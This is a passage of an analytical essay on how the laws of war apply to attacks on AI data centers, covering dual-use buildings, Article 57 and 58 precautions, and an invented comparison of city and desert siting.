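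Customary law still binds those states, because it applies whether or not a country has joined a treaty. Jensen notes that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that Article 58 is customary law, along with Article 57, which covers precautions by attackers. In a war between the United States and China, customary law would probably matter more than the treaty.

#### When a data center becomes a target

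Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a building is a target only if that particular building helps the military now or is going to later, so a company's contract with an army does not make all its buildings targets. Storing intelligence or running AI for military planning would count, but storing personnel files on park rangers would not. A building where the army once trained a model would not count either if it no longer had any military use.

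Iran may have failed this test. It said it attacked the data centers to find out what role they played, but an attacker must establish that before firing. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the facilities were very probably purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* argues that attacking data centers with both military and civilian users can make strategic sense. That may explain Iran's motive, but the attack would be lawful only if these particular buildings had a military use, which remains unclear.

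American guidance gives attackers more latitude. Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol*, which collects official statements up to 2019, shows that the Pentagon considers whether an object helps an enemy sustain a war, as well as fight it, when deciding what counts as a military objective. A rival that adopted this reading could call many large commercial data centers military objectives. The Pentagon used to deny that the law presumes doubtful objects to be civilian, but its current manual, quoted by Just Security, tells commanders to presume that objects are protected unless their information indicates a military target.

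A peacetime strike to prevent superintelligence would be harder to justify. The United Nations Charter generally prohibits the use of force, so the attacker would first have to justify using it. The strike would also begin an armed conflict, so the rules on targets would apply too. If the target state's armed forces planned to use the AI, the attacker could cite the data center's intended military use. If they did not, preventing the dominance that the AI might one day bring looks more like a speculative advantage than a definite one. This is an inference from the general rules, and governments that felt threatened would surely argue otherwise.

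#### Buildings with both military and civilian users

Kahn reported in *Fortune* that American military cloud networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. A lawyer quoted by *The Intercept* said the prevailing view is that if a shared data center is useful enough to the military, "the entire physical object" can become a target.

Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to civilian equipment in a data center that also does military work. Suppose 50 of a building's 1,000 server racks do military work. On the view that Just Security attributes to the United States and Israel, an attacker need not count damage to the other 950 when deciding whether the harm is excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count damage to civilian servers it can identify, and must consider less destructive methods,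 such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone. The Red Cross view protects civilians better, but an attacker will rarely know which racks are civilian.

The law gives even less protection against the loss of online services. Lawyers agree that inconvenience does not count as harm, but they have not settled whether a system that stops working without physical damage ever does. Trouble reaching a bank account in Dubai would count only if it led to something like severe hunger. In an example from the American guidance, an attacker planning to destroy a power plant must consider the deaths of patients at a connected hospital if they would soon follow, but may ignore remote harms that are hard to predict. An attack that stopped payments for millions of people might therefore add almost nothing to the harm an attacker must consider.

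#### The defender's duties

Article 51(7) would prohibit a government from putting civilians beside a military data center to protect it. Proving that purpose would be difficult if the site also had cheap power and good data lines. If a government did use civilians as a shield, Article 51(8) would still require the attacker to count them, but the attacker could lawfully strike the data center if the expected harm to civilians was not excessive.

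Article 58 is the closest the law comes to requiring remote siting, and it covers only military objectives. A company that runs a chatbot for the public has no duty under it to build in a remote place. The duty matters once a data center takes on military work or seems likely to. Strictly speaking, it applies to governments at war, but according to the commentary Jensen quotes, they should take some measures in peacetime, including preventing construction in certain places. Acting early makes sense for data centers because nobody can move them once a war has started.

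The word "feasible" gives governments a lot of freedom. The Air University guide quotes the Pentagon's view that keeping military objectives out of densely populated areas "often may not be feasible", partly because forces need the shelter, power and communications found there. A company could make much the same case for building an AI data center near a city. Yet the guide also quotes a Pentagon targeting publication that calls failure to separate military objectives from populated areas a violation of the law of war.

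A government can also comply by moving military work out of shared data centers instead of relocating the centers themselves. South Korea built a separate data center for defense, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained data centers that can operate apart from civilian ones. SMEX, a digital-rights group, asks governments, operators and the companies that rent space in data centers to take precautions to keep the centers from becoming lawful targets.

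Hickey and colleagues doubt that many companies can physically separate military and civilian work yet. Cloud providers often separate the data with software while keeping both kinds on the same machines, which protects the data from other customers but not from physical attack. When a government buys an ordinary commercial service, the provider may have no practical way to separate the government's work from other customers' work. Separation should be easier for a company training a new model at a site it has not yet built.

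Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires governments to try to keep military objectives away from nuclear power stations. It also restricts attacks on nearby objectives if they could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A data center built beside a reactor for its electricity might therefore have more legal protection than one standing alone. But if an attacker ignored the law, or missed the data center and hit the reactor, fallout could reach people far away, and a remote location would do much less to protect civilians.

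### The same data center in two places

Suppose a company builds the same data center either beside a city or in a desert 100 miles from the nearest town. Half its chips train an advanced model, and the other half run payment apps and other services for 5 million people. The city site shares a substation with 150,000 homes, while the desert site has its own power plant. In either place, a rival attacks the buildings and their power supply with 20 conventional missiles and kills 40 workers. At the city site, two of the missiles hit houses and kill 30 people each.

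| Harm from the attack | Beside a city | In a desert |
|---|---|---|
| Workers killed | 40 | 40 |
| Residents killed | 60 | 0 |
| Homes without electricity | 150,000 | 0 |
| People without online services | 5 million | 5 million |

All the numbers are invented, but the last row would be the same in both places with any numbers. The company could reduce that figure by keeping copies of the services elsewhere. The copies would have to be far apart, or one round of attacks could disable them together, as happened in the Emirates.

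A data center's location may determine whether the rival attacks it at all. Suppose the rival's leaders expect a strike that kills 100 people to cause a wider war 30 percent of the time, and a strike that kills 40 to cause one 20 percent of the time. They think either strike would certainly stop the project, and they fear the other country's dominance exactly as much as a wider war. They will then attack the site where 100 people would die only if they think the project has more than a 30 percent chance of bringing dominance, but they will attack the site where 40 would die if they think that chance is above 20 percent.

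| Project's chance of bringing dominance, in the rival's view | Beside a city | In a desert |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No attack | No attack |
| 25% | No attack | Attack: 40 deaths and a 20% chance of war |
| 40% | Attack: 100 deaths and a 30% chance of war | Attack: 40 deaths and a 20% chance of war |

If a wider war would kill a million people, moving the 40 percent project to the desert prevents about 100,000 expected deaths, while moving the 25 percent project adds about 200,000 because it leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. On these assumptions, remote siting saves lives overall only if projects like the 40 percent one are more than twice as common as projects like the 25 percent one.

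Both effects come from the assumption that fewer deaths make a wider war less likely. If the chance of war were 20 percent at either site, the rival would attack the same projects at both, and remote siting would simply save 60 residents and keep the power on in 150,000 homes. Someone who thinks low casualties would calm the victim should therefore also expect them to encourage the attacker.

The calculation leaves out any harm from the project itself, and the chance that a company expecting an attack would never start the project, in which case nobody would die at either site. But the company might think its project had almost no chance of bringing dominance, build it in the desert, and then be attacked by a rival that disagreed.

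The law would also favor an attack on the desert site if the country had built both data centers and they did the same military work. Article 57(3) requires an attacker with a choice of targets offering a similar military advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. The American guidance applies the rule only when all other factors are equal, and gives the example of cutting a railroad in open country instead of bombing a station near people's homes.
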